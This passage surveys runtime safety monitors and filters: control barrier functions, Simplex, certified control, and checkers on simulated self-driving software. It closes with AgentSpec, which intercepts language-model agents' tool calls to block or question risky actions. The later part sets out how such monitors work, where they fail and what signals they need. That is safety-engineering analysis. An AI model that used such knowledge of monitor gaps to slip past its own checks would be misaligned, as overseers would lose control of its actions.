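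Take a vehicle whose controller sets its speed directly. It is 20 m from a stationary obstacle and must stay at least 5 m away. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle and *u* the commanded speed towards it. Then *h* = *d* − 5, which is 15 at the start, and d*h*/d*t* = −*u*. With *α* = 0.5 per second the condition becomes

*u* ≤ 0.5(*d* − 5),

so at 20 m the speed may not exceed 7.5 metres per second. If the controller asks for 6, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If it asks for 10, the filter sends 7.5, the smallest change that satisfies the condition. At 10 m from the obstacle the limit has fallen to 2.5.

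To see why this works, multiply *h* by e^(*αt*) and differentiate:

d/d*t*(e^(*αt*)*h*) = e^(*αt*)(d*h*/d*t* + *αh*) ≥ 0.

The product therefore never decreases, so *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−*αt*). Since *h* starts at 15, it stays positive, and the vehicle never comes within 5 m of the obstacle. After two seconds, for example, the vehicle is still at least 10.5 m away.

The theorem in Ames and colleagues assumes that the designer knows the equations of motion, that the filter has access to the current state, and that in every state some available command satisfies the inequality. It also requires that commands do not change too abruptly with the state and that *h* is not flat at the boundary. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows that under small disturbances the guarantee still holds, but for a somewhat larger set. If the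 vehicle can run up to 0.5 metres per second faster than commanded, *h* may fall to −1, so the vehicle keeps 4 m instead of 5. A designer who knows the size of the error can compensate by requiring 6 m.

A real car's brakes and throttle change its acceleration. The derivative of *d* − 5 is then the negative of the car's current speed, which no command can change instantly, so the filter has nothing to adjust. The designer has to include speed in *h*, usually through the stopping distance, and check that the brakes are strong enough to satisfy the inequality everywhere. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, note that this check is not straightforward when commands have limits, as they do on every physical machine.

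### How a delay breaks the proof

Now suppose that each speed command takes effect half a second after the filter approves it. Delays of a few tenths of a second are typical of automated vehicles, according to Molnar and colleagues. Writing *τ* for the delay, the vehicle's speed at time *t* is the command from time *t* − *τ*. The filter checked that command against the distance at the time, so what it has secured is

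d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*(*t* − *τ*).

The proof requires −*αh*(*t*) on the right-hand side. While the vehicle is approaching, *h* was larger half a second ago than it is now, so the filter allows a higher speed than the proof permits.

Suppose the vehicle is already travelling at 7.5 metres per second when it is 20 m away. Half a second later it is at 16.25 m, where the limit is 5.6 metres per second, but it is only now carrying out the command approved at 20 m, so it is still travelling at 7.5. The quantity d*h*/d*t* + *αh*, which the proof requires to be at least zero, is −7.5 + 5.6, or about −1.9. The product in the derivation can now decrease, so the rest of the proof does not follow.

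The vehicle may avoid a collision even if the proof fails. With a half-second delay, this particular vehicle still stays at least 5 m from the obstacle if the filter keeps lowering its speed, because the delay is short compared with the two seconds (1/*α*) over which the filter brings it to rest. With a two-second delay, it would reach the 5 m limit at 7.5 m/s. Even a half-second delay is too long if the vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when the obstacle first appears 20 m away, since it covers the 15 m margin before a new command takes effect.

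*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) repairs the proof by checking each command against the state the system will be in when the command takes effect. The filter predicts that state from the equations of motion and a stored record of the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. In the example, it would predict a distance of 16.25 m and approve 5.6 metres per second. The filter cannot change commands already sent, so the theorem has to assume that they keep the system safe during the first delay.

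The repair also depends on knowing the delay. In a simulated cruise control with a delay of 1.2 seconds, a filter that didn't account for the delay broke both the distance rule and the acceleration limit, and adding prediction fixed this. When Kiss and colleagues set the predictor's delay to 0.6 seconds instead, the car broke the distance rule again, until they added a safety margin for prediction errors. That margin is also backed by a proof, which holds only if the designer can bound the error.

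If the obstacle can move, the filter must also predict its motion. Molnar and colleagues handle this with worst-case bounds on the errors in the obstacle's measured position and speed. For the earlier vehicle, which has no delay, the speed limit at 20 m falls from 7.5 to 5.5 metres per second if the measured distance could be wrong by 1 m and the obstacle could approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. If the distance is exact but the obstacle could approach at 7.5 metres per second, the limit at that distance is zero.

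### Systems outside these guarantees

Hitching a trailer to a car may invalidate these proofs, because the trailer changes how the car responds to its brakes. A machine that changes in use therefore needs either a model that changes with it or bounds wide enough to cover every condition it will meet. Wide bounds can keep a system safe but make it useless, as the moving obstacle example shows. If the designers cannot state any bounds, the system has no guarantee.

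For software agents, whether a shield is practical depends on the rule. Nobody can list everything a website might return to a browsing agent, but a shield needs a model of only the part of the environment that its rule concerns. For a rule that an account must never be overdrawn, the abstraction has to describe how transfers and other charges change the balance, and a bank could supply that. A rule against damaging a company's reputation would need a model of how customers and journalists react.

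Simplex also requires a verified backup, and for many machines nobody knows how to produce one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that engineers can compute a backup and a switching rule directly when the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear. No direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which include most vehicles driven hard.

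All of these methods also need somewhere safe for the system to end up, and some systems cannot just stop. A walking robot cannot freeze halfway through a step, and a system that controls a patient's breathing cannot switch off. For such systems, engineers must find a pattern that is safe to repeat indefinitely, such as an aircraft's holding circle, and prove that the system can always reach it.

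Finally, the rule must be expressible in quantities that the monitor measures. *Certified Control* notes that a paper bag and a falling rock can produce the same readings from a laser scanner, which measures an object's shape and size. A rule to brake for rocks and drive over bags therefore can't be written in terms of those readings. This is the observation limit again, and a perfect model of the car does not remove it. Rules that something must eventually happen are out of reach for a different reason. Abate and colleagues exclude them because guaranteeing that a system reaches its goal would amount to designing the whole controller, which Simplex was meant to avoid.

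### Checking the backup plan at run time

Black-box Simplex removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. Mehmood and colleagues let both controllers be wrong and verify each plan as it is made:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a complete plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere permanently safe, such as a stop.
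3. The decision module uses the model to check the plan. If the plan is safe under every disturbance the model allows, the module stores it in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command of whichever plan is stored, and the module keeps the rest.

If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan. The module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so by induction it always has one. This argument holds whatever either controller outputs. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe. Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to stay safe and the other parts always find it.

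In simulation, black-box Simplex kept aircraft safely apart despite real errors in the backup. Three F-16s using neural-network collision avoidance alone passed within 175 feet of each other. With black-box Simplex around the same networks, they stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. Fifteen aircraft also kept the required distance. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but black-box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended straight lines.

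These results come from a favourable setting, because one decision module plans for all the aircraft together. A car's module cannot control the other drivers, so its model would have to cover everything they might do, and far fewer plans would pass the check. The method also needs an accurate model, a safe initial plan (for the aircraft, flying in clockwise circles), and a final state that is safe forever.

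It also needs fast computation. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating fifteen aircraft one after another would therefore run at less than four times real time. Checking a minute of flight would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses a new command every two seconds. Faster code or parallel processors would help. A late answer reduces performance but not safety, because the stored plan remains valid.

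### Making the main system supply the evidence

Both versions of Simplex rely on the perception software to locate objects correctly. If that software reports an obstacle 40 m away when it is really 20 m away, the barrier filter in the worked example will allow a speed of 17.5 metres per second instead of 7.5. *Certified Control* argues that perception is the most error-prone part of a self-driving car, and that giving the monitor its own simplified perception would not solve the problem. If a simple monitor brakes for a few nearby laser returns, it will brake for snowflakes, but if it ignores them, it may miss a motorcycle.

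The MIT team has the main system submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action, and the sensors sign them cryptographically so that the main system cannot alter them. To drive straight ahead, the system must submit laser readings that cover the lane beyond the car's stopping distance, with no gap large enough to hide an obstacle. Each reading shows that the beam travelled freely as far as the point it hit. The main system does the difficult work of discarding readings from snowflakes, and the monitor checks only that the remaining readings cover the lane. If the main system misclassifies a branch as snow and discards those readings too, it leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

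The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear apart from confetti, and rejected them when the main system had filtered out the cables. The monitor's code is 82 lines long, against more than 2,200 for the main system's part, which makes it short enough to verify realistically. At 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour, the chosen setting could only rule out obstacles at least 90 cm wide, so it could rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting would need more readings and more time to check them.

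Certified control removes the need to trust perception, but not the need to trust the sensors, the brakes and the stopping distance. It also demands more of the main system than Simplex does, because the system must produce evidence that is easier to check than to find. The MIT team contrasts designs that can do this with end-to-end learning, but an end-to-end car could still use certified control if its network outputs a path and its sensors can sign their data. The monitor does not depend on how the readings were selected, so a separate program could assemble the certificate for that path.

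Evidence is harder to supply for rules based on convention, such as lane-keeping. There, the certificate contains a camera image and the proposed lane lines, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, correctly spaced and visible in the image. On recorded drives, the monitor caught several real errors in a lane detector. It also rejected certificates when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the lines, so a car that relied on it would need a safe fallback on roads that human drivers manage every day.

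## Experiments on self-driving software

Control theorists usually assume that a monitor already has the car's position, its speed and the state of the surrounding road. Driving programs differ in whether they supply this information and in what form. Researchers have attached enforcement techniques to several complete driving programs in simulators, where they can repeat the same dangerous junction scenario many times.

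### Repairing a planned path

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents an enforcement technique for modular driving systems and tests it on Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving program. Earlier techniques for cars mostly applied the emergency brake when a collision was near. REDriver covers a wider range of rules, including those on traffic lights, lane changes and speed, and changes the car's plan before the car acts on it.

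Apollo's planner sends the controller a list of waypoints, typically hundreds. Each waypoint gives the car's intended position, speed, acceleration, steering and gear at one future moment. REDriver adds a program between the planner and the controller that reads every list and can edit it. Another program checks the controller's commands for settings that the waypoints do not include, such as whether the fog lights are on. Neither program needs access to the internals of the planner or the controller.

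REDriver's user writes each traffic rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. One such rule requires a car that reaches a red light to slow to below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds. REDriver scores every plan by how far it stays from breaking the rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan's top speed is 85 km/h, the score is 5. A score of zero or less means the plan breaks the rule. REDriver repairs a plan when its score falls to a threshold, which engineers can set above zero in case other road users do not move as predicted.

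Sun and colleagues give the example of a car 44 m from a stop line. Its plan would put it 0.75 m past the line after eight seconds, when the light will be red. REDriver finds the earliest waypoint where the score is below the threshold, set here at 10. That waypoint is at six seconds, where the car would be 8.15 m from the line and the score is 6.15. REDriver then calculates how strongly each quantity affects the score and changes the one with the most effect, in this case the distance to the line. Moving the six-second waypoint back by 7.7 m raises the score there to 13.85.

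The repair is quick but crude, because REDriver does not check whether a car could drive the edited path. In this example, the car would have to cover about 3 m in the two seconds before the moved waypoint and nearly 17 m in the two seconds after it. Sun and colleagues accept this because modelling how the quantities constrain one another would amount to rebuilding the planner. The planner also issues new plans continually, so an odd waypoint is soon replaced. But they prove only that each repair raises the plan's score, so the car may still break the rule. A control barrier function would guarantee compliance if its assumptions held.

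### Results at three junctions

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in scenarios where Apollo broke a traffic law more than half the time. For three junctions, they ran Apollo 100 times alone and then 100 times with REDriver at each of 13 thresholds. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the car obeyed the law on traffic lights.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, worst threshold | REDriver, best threshold |
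|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 24 | 96 |
| T-junction | 45 | 39 | 55 |

At the double-lined and single-direction junctions, Apollo was too cautious and stopped at green lights when it had room to go. REDriver made it drive on, which cut the average journey at the double-lined junction from 71 seconds to about 45. The improvement at these junctions was therefore in obeying traffic law, and it is not evidence that REDriver prevents crashes.

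The T-junction had heavy traffic, and Apollo sometimes responded with a stop command. By design, that command overrides the planned path, so REDriver was then editing a path the car was not following. This breaks the condition that every effect must pass through a checkpoint, although the command that bypassed it here was a cautious one. The rise from 45 to 55 may also be due to chance. Two batches of 100 runs of identical software with a pass rate near one half would differ by ten or more roughly one time in six, and 55 was the best result among 13 settings.

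The results at the best thresholds slightly overstate REDriver's performance, because Sun and colleagues found those thresholds on the same scenarios that they report. Still, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 gave at least 85 passes at the first two junctions, so the exact choice matters little within that range. At 1.0 and above, REDriver began to repair plans that were already good, and the share of plans it edited at the T-junction rose from 8 to 52 per cent.

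Across the wider set of traffic laws, REDriver enforced 7 of 14 entries, counting an entry as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half the runs. Sun and colleagues attribute the seven failures to missing support in the simulator. For instance, REDriver ordered the fog lights on, but the simulated car had none, so the command had no effect. The other failures included rules on turn signals and overtaking. If Sun and colleagues are right, we can't infer anything about REDriver's limits from these failures, but half the entries still lack a successful test. Checking a plan took under 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, so time was not an obstacle.

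### The signals REDriver needs

REDriver's rules draw on 17 variables and 16 functions, and Sun and colleagues wrote an adapter to extract them from Apollo's messages. Some values, such as the car's speed, appear in the messages directly, but the adapter has to compute others. For example, to find the speed of the car ahead four seconds from now, it compares the self-driving car's planned position at that moment with the predicted path of every other vehicle.

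| Signal | Where Apollo supplies it | In an end-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Planned speed, acceleration and direction | The planner's waypoints | Present if the network outputs a path, absent if it outputs steering and pedal commands |
| Distance to the next stop line or junction | The planned position and the map | May be absent, because the system may have no detailed map |
| Colour of the traffic light, and whether it is blinking | The predicted surroundings | May exist only as activations inside the network |
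| Whether a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within a given distance | The predicted movements of other road users | Absent unless the network outputs objects and forecasts |
| Amount of fog or snow | The predicted surroundings | May be absent |
| Fog lights and hazard lights | The controller's commands | Depends on the software that operates the lights |

An end-to-end system that outputs a path may supply REDriver with nothing else. REDriver could then enforce a fixed speed limit but not the rule about red lights, because it would have neither the light's colour nor the distance to the stop line. REDriver also assumes that the sensor data reaching Apollo is accurate, so it would not detect Apollo mistaking a red light for a green one.

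### Modular and end-to-end driving compared

Developers have good reasons to give up the interfaces that REDriver uses. In a modular system, as Guan and colleagues describe it, each part has a clear job, and engineers can often trace a fault to one part. But each part passes on only a summary of what it received. A perception program may score well at detecting objects yet miss the ones that matter most for the next manoeuvre, and the planner cannot recover details that perception has discarded. Training a single system on the final driving task lets its earlier layers learn to detect what planning requires.

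The drawback is that faults are harder to locate. A network may also learn shortcuts, such as predicting the car's next movement from its current speed while making little use of the camera images. Such a network can do well when researchers compare its paths with recorded human drives, because most drivers keep moving much as they were, but it can fail when something enters the road.

Enforcement can use only the outputs that a network still produces while the car is driving. Guan and colleagues distinguish these from outputs produced only during training. For example, a developer might train a network to draw a map of its surroundings because this improves its driving, then remove the map-drawing part to save computing time. A checker that relies on the map would then not work in the car.

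A modular design does not guarantee access either. If a manufacturer encrypts the messages between its planner and its controller, an outsider cannot insert a checker there. Conversely, the developer of an end-to-end system can expose any intermediate results it chooses.

### A checker for end-to-end systems

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods like REDriver as tightly coupled to Apollo and difficult to extend to end-to-end systems. It presents Argus, a technique built for three end-to-end research systems, TCP, UniAD and VAD. Each system outputs a short series of waypoints and a desired speed, which a conventional controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. Argus sits between the network and that controller, much as REDriver sits between Apollo's planner and controller. The two methods differ mainly in where they get information about the scene.

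Argus builds its own bird's-eye view of the car's surroundings with BEVFormer, a separate neural network that combines the images from the car's cameras. The view contains the position, speed, heading and size of nearby vehicles, as well as pedestrians, obstacles, road edges and stop signals. Argus then projects the car and everything around it three seconds ahead, enlarging each outline over that time to allow for errors. It checks for collisions, for stop signals that the car is about to run, and for a car that has stalled where it has no reason to stop.

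For a collision or a stop signal, Argus takes over only when most of its last five checks have found the hazard. It then replaces the network's path with one from a rule-based driver, which keeps its distance from whatever is ahead and can steer around stationary obstacles. Control returns to the network after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard. This is close to Simplex, except that nobody has verified the rule-based driver in advance for every situation in which it might have to take over.

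Wang and colleagues report that Argus raised the driving score by 150.30 per cent on average. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for violations, with a maximum of 100. The average is the mean of the percentage gains on two sets of routes. On the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark, the score rose by 53.88 per cent on average, for example from 44.6 to 68.6 for UniAD. On 20 much longer routes it rose by 246.72 per cent, with UniAD going from 0.50 to 2.11, but no system finished any of these routes with or without Argus. The Bench2Drive result is more informative because the scores on the longer routes started close to zero.

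The figure of 64.38 per cent for violations prevented by Argus is likewise an average of six percentages, covering three kinds of violation on two benchmarks. On Bench2Drive, Argus roughly halved UniAD's collision rate, from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre. That is still a collision about every 200 m, which is far from safe, although these routes consist largely of staged hazards and so produce far higher rates than ordinary driving.

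Wang and colleagues also ran Argus with perfect information about the scene, taken directly from the simulator. Violations of stop signals fell to zero, but around four collisions per kilometre remained. This is hard to reconcile with their formal guarantee that the car stays safe if perception and the model of its motion are accurate. The proof covers running into a vehicle ahead but not every other kind of crash, and the forecast for the next three seconds can be wrong even when the current positions are correct.

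### How far Argus carries over

Wang and colleagues also applied Argus to Apollo, making it one of the few techniques with results on both kinds of architecture. Argus raised the share of Bench2Drive routes that Apollo completed without a violation from 12.7 to 36.8 per cent, and REDriver raised it to 30.5 per cent. REDriver's result suggests that it works outside the setting in which it was first tested, because the test used CARLA, a different simulator from the one Sun and colleagues had used, and a benchmark not designed around Chinese traffic law.

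Argus can work with more driving systems than REDriver because it supplies most of the scene information itself. It still needs the planned waypoints and speed, the next navigation point, the car's position, speed and heading, and a camera feed. It must also be able to withhold the network's path and send another. Wang and colleagues tuned its settings for each system on a small set of routes, so porting it requires some testing as well as an adapter.

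A network that outputs only steering and pedal commands does not meet these requirements, though Argus might still be usable with one. Argus reduces each planned path to an acceleration and a steering angle before projecting the car forward, and an engineer could estimate both from the commands. The projection would then assume that the car holds the same command for three seconds, which is a poor prediction of what a network will do in the middle of a turn.

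Argus is also slower when it does its own perception. Its monitor took 365 milliseconds per frame, nearly all of it in BEVFormer, compared with under 4 milliseconds when the simulator supplied the scene. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5 m in 365 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues point out that the monitor runs in parallel with the driving network and is faster than UniAD, which needed 535 milliseconds. But each simulation frame represents only 50 milliseconds of driving, so neither program kept up with real time on this hardware.

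### A guard on the final command

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) describes a guard that acts further out, on the last commands before the car moves. It corrects throttle, braking and steering commands without retraining the network that issued them. The guard is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network's output with explicit rules.

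The guard represents each command as two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one, *u*, that runs from full braking at −1 to full throttle at 1. Four rules set upper limits on *u* based on obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth rule limits steering and becomes stricter as the car goes faster. The guard then projects the network's command onto the set of allowed commands, meaning it picks the closest allowed one. This is simple because each rule limits only one of the two numbers. If the network outputs *u* = 0.6 while the speed rule allows at most 0.2 and the pedestrian rule at most −0.3, the guard sends −0.3 and leaves the steering unchanged.

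Several of the limits rearrange the stopping condition from the wall example. For a car that brakes at a rate *a* and has a distance *d* left, the highest safe speed is

*v*_stop = √(2*ad*).

With 10 m left and braking at 5 m/s², this gives √(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 m/s. The guard subtracts the car's actual speed from this and divides by a constant to get a limit on *u*. If the constant is 4 m/s, a car travelling at 12 m/s gets a limit of (10 − 12)/4 = −0.5, so it must brake at half strength or more. A car travelling at 8 m/s gets a limit of 0.5 and may still accelerate gently.

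Calculating *v*_stop requires *d*, the distance to the red light. A steering and throttle command doesn't contain that distance, so without another source for it, there is no limit to apply. If that source overestimates the distance, the limit will be too lax, as with the barrier filter.

### Whether the guard fits any end-to-end system

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the guard architecture-independent and state that it attaches to any end-to-end model that "exposes its scene signals". The guard reads detected objects with their positions and types, a labelled bird's-eye map, radar returns, and the network's planned waypoints. It acts on the car's outermost interface, which every car has, but it depends on intermediate results that many networks do not provide. A checker's reach therefore depends on what it reads as well as where it intervenes.

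The tests of the guard used one main network, TransFuser v6, which happens to supply all of these signals and uses cameras, a laser scanner and radar. Results from one network cannot show that the guard is independent of architecture. A camera-only car would lack the radar, which the guard uses to measure speeds and to detect objects that the network does not recognise.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reply that developers can add output heads where signals are missing, without changing the driving policy. A head is a small network that reads a larger one's activations and produces a particular output, such as a list of objects. This is reasonable for a developer who has the weights, labelled driving data and time to train the heads, but it is little use to an outsider without access to the internals. Adding heads also removes one of the guard's advantages, that it has no learned components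 of its own. And a head can only extract what the network has computed. If the network never learned to represent the distance to a stop line because it drives well enough without that information, the head may be unreliable in the rare scenes where the guard has to act.

In the tests, the guard helped most on unfamiliar roads. Fail2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA, has 100 pairs of routes, each staging the same hazard once with familiar objects and once with objects or layouts absent from the network's training. On the unfamiliar routes, the share of runs completed cleanly rose from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent, which the paper reports as a 15 per cent improvement. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of runs. This was the largest proportional fall, and the abstract cites it as "up to 53 per cent". Each route was run three times, so the fall was from 19 collisions to 9,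 and the exact percentage is uncertain. The fall in collisions with fixed objects, from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent, is firmer evidence. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves but took the figures without the guard from a public leaderboard, so some of the difference may come from the set-up.

On familiar routes the guard slightly reduced clean completions, from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent. On Bench2Drive they fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent, so failures rose about fivefold, from 1.0 to 5.2 per cent. The guard can only slow the car or limit its steering. On the unfamiliar routes, runs in which the car drove too slowly rose from 72 to 92 per cent, and more runs timed out. In one scene the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car because it had no other safe command to send. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should distinguish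 a cautious stop from a crash. That is fair, although stopping in a live traffic lane is not always safe.

### Checking a path without a better one to offer

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) separates the benefit of checking a path from the benefit of having a good alternative. Its runtime software uses its own picture of the scene to check the paths that a driving network proposes. If it rejects them all, a language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or steering around an obstacle, and the software checks that too. The researchers tested these parts on Fail2Drive by adding them one at a time to a network called SparseDriveV2.

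| Version | Routes completed cleanly | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With checking of proposed paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better scene detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| All of these, with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Checking alone removed nearly four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful journeys, because the car often had no better option than to stop. Better detection then improved both figures. Recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again but caused more collisions than stopping would have. The last row shows how much the results would improve if the checker had perfect knowledge of the scene, and the paper concludes that perception is the main remaining bottleneck.

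The paper also compares the full *AutoAgent0* system with six other ways of supervising SparseDriveV2, including one that brakes whenever the distance to another vehicle becomes unsafe. All six lowered the success rate from 63.8 per cent to between 46 and 61 per cent, while *AutoAgent0* raised it to 83.8 per cent. Adding a simple safety filter to a driving network will probably cause some loss of useful driving unless the filter has a capable fallback.

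This is the broadest test of reach among these experiments, covering five driving networks on two benchmarks without retraining any of them. Performance improved in every case. The weaker the network, the more it gained on Fail2Drive, with success rising by 37 percentage points for UniAD but only 5 for the much stronger BridgeDrive. Part of UniAD's gain came from better sensing. UniAD drives with cameras alone, and the runtime software added a laser scanner and an object detector taken from BridgeDrive, as well as newly trained modules for pedestrians and obstacles.

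A checker with its own perception can therefore work with driving software that exposes only a path, provided that someone installs the sensors on the car and trains the detector. The language model in this design takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, which is fast enough for a car that has already stopped at a blockage but too slow for one about to hit something.

### What simulation cannot show

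All of these results come from simulated cars. Simulation in which traffic reacts to the car is better evidence than replaying recorded drives because, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) notes, the other vehicles in a replay do not respond to the car. But according to Guan and colleagues, reactive simulation alone cannot show whether results carry over to real roads, how a system handles rare events whose meaning a simulator does not reproduce, or which behaviour people would prefer in an ambiguous situation.

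Researchers test on routes full of hazards because ordinary driving would take too long to produce any, so a larger share of takeovers would probably be needless on real roads. On such test routes, about 64 per cent of Argus's takeovers counted as necessary because they came within three seconds before a violation. If hazards on real roads were ten times rarer per kilometre and false alarms stayed as frequent, Argus would make 36 needless takeovers for every 6.4 necessary ones, so only about 15 per cent would be necessary. Real hazards are probably much rarer than that. The losses on Bench2Drive with the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues are mild evidence of the same effect, since the network drove those routes almost perfectly without help.

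A simulator also removes many of the obstacles to attaching a checker to a real car. Researchers can pause the simulated world while a slow program finishes, read the exact position of every vehicle, and insert code wherever they like, and the brakes respond as the model predicts. On a real car, engineers would need the manufacturer's permission to intercept the path, a computer fast enough to check it, and a braking figure that holds on wet roads with worn tyres. A good simulated result shows that the signals are sufficient for a useful check, at least in the tested scenes, but not that anyone could obtain them in a particular production car.

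### What companies disclose about cars on the road

Little public information exists about deployed systems. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, gives one of the clearer accounts. It has replaced many specialised programs with fewer, larger models, but has not merged everything into one network that turns images into steering commands. A separate layer in the car checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision.

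Waymo calls this separate layer non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale. Its account shows that a company can fit a path checker to a heavily learned driving system and use it in service. The account is weak evidence of how much the checker contributes, because it includes no figures on how often the checker intervenes. The layer is also partly learned, unlike the short, verifiable monitors that control engineers favour. And Waymo designed the driving software and the checker together, which is much easier than fitting a checker to someone else's car.

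The chip maker NVIDIA has described another arrangement for cars that use its Alpamayo models, which reason about a scene before choosing a path. A conventional driving program and a reasoning model each produce a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and picks one in real time, according to Nikkei Business's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit in Japan. Like Simplex, this arrangement always keeps a conventional alternative available, but the manufacturer must build and maintain two complete driving systems.

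Public documents do not show which signals most other companies' software exposes. Guan and colleagues caution that companies may use learned planners in proprietary systems without publishing the architectures, so the research literature may not represent the software in cars on the road.

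## Experiments on language-model agents built with different frameworks

Someone guarding a language-model agent usually has better access to the system than an outsider has to a production car. Many agent frameworks are open source, so a developer can read the code that carries out tool calls and put a check in front of it. But frameworks arrange that code differently, and an agent that manages files has little in common with one that plans a robot's movements. Researchers have often measured how well a check works on one kind of agent, but they have seldom tested whether it still works when moved to another framework.

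### How AgentSpec works

Wang and colleagues wrote their rule on payments to Bob in a rule language called AgentSpec. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, the check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply, and the enforcement is what happens when it applies. In Bob's case, the trigger is an attempted transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out an action that the rule's author chose in advance, or tell the language model that its plan breaks the rule and have it plan again.

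Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on version 0.3.13 of LangChain, where it intercepts the function that runs the agent's loop of actions and results. It can intervene before an action, after the result arrives, or when the agent finishes its task, but only intervening before an action can prevent it. Each condition AgentSpec checks is a short Python function that reads the user's request and the agent's history and returns true or false. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with agent runs of 10 to 25 seconds.

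### Tests on code, household robots and cars

The code test used 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, 30 in each of 25 risk categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases. AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs, and human reviewers then let 58 of them run because they were harmless. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90 per cent of risky cases, but 333 out of 422 is 79 per cent. The higher figure is consistent with leaving out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for, which gives 333 out of 364, or 91 per cent.

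Wang and colleagues wrote one rule for each category, based on a description of the risk. The result is good evidence that AgentSpec can express rules against known dangers, but weaker evidence about dangers nobody has described. Every instruction in the test was risky, so it also didn't measure how often the rules would needlessly interrupt ordinary programming.

The household test included safe tasks as well as hazardous ones. A robot agent planned each task as a series of steps, such as finding a mug, filling it and pouring. Without AgentSpec, it completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category. With AgentSpec, it completed none in any of the ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. One rule, which accounted for 96 hazardous cases, lets the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as allowed to get wet, such as houseplants.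 This rule would also stop the robot from filling a birdbath until someone added birdbaths to the list.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentSpec on the Apollo driving system in eight scenarios in which the car had broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck. With rules adapted from an earlier tool, FixDrive, the car complied in every run. Unlike REDriver, which edits the planned path, these rules change the planner's settings. For example, one rule sets the following distance to 10 m and the yielding distance to 15 m when another vehicle is within 10 m. The conditions and actions also came from earlier work on Apollo, so the researchers did not have to connect AgentSpec to the car from scratch.

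Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For driving, o1 received no examples of violations, and its rules handled 5 of the 8 scenarios. Two failures came from a rule that gave the wrong response to traffic lights, and the third came from a rule that limited speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. One of the successful rules was crude and stopped the car abruptly for any obstacle within 5 m. For household robots, 95.56 per cent of the interventions were correct, but the rules caught only 70.96 per cent of the hazards. Current models would probably write better rules than o1, which dates from 2024, but no model can write a working rule that depends on a fact the agent's software does not expose.

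### Is AgentSpec framework-agnostic?

Wang and colleagues describe AgentSpec as framework-agnostic. They ran experiments in three fields, but for Microsoft's AutoGen they only name the function an engineer would need to intercept.

| Setting | Events | Example of a condition | Example of an intervention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | A call to the Python interpreter | The command is destructive | Ask the user | Tested |
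| Household robot | Find, pick, pour, turn on and other steps | The object is fragile | Stop the robot | Tested |
| Apollo car | Red light detected, rain started | An obstacle is within a given distance | Change the following distance | Tested |
| AutoGen agent | A call to the framework's tool handler | None given | None given | Described only |

The rules kept the same form across fields, but each field needed its own events, conditions and actions. For example, a rule about pouring does not apply to a car. The experiments therefore support only the claim that engineers can write useful rules for very different agents in one language, once they have connected that language to each agent.

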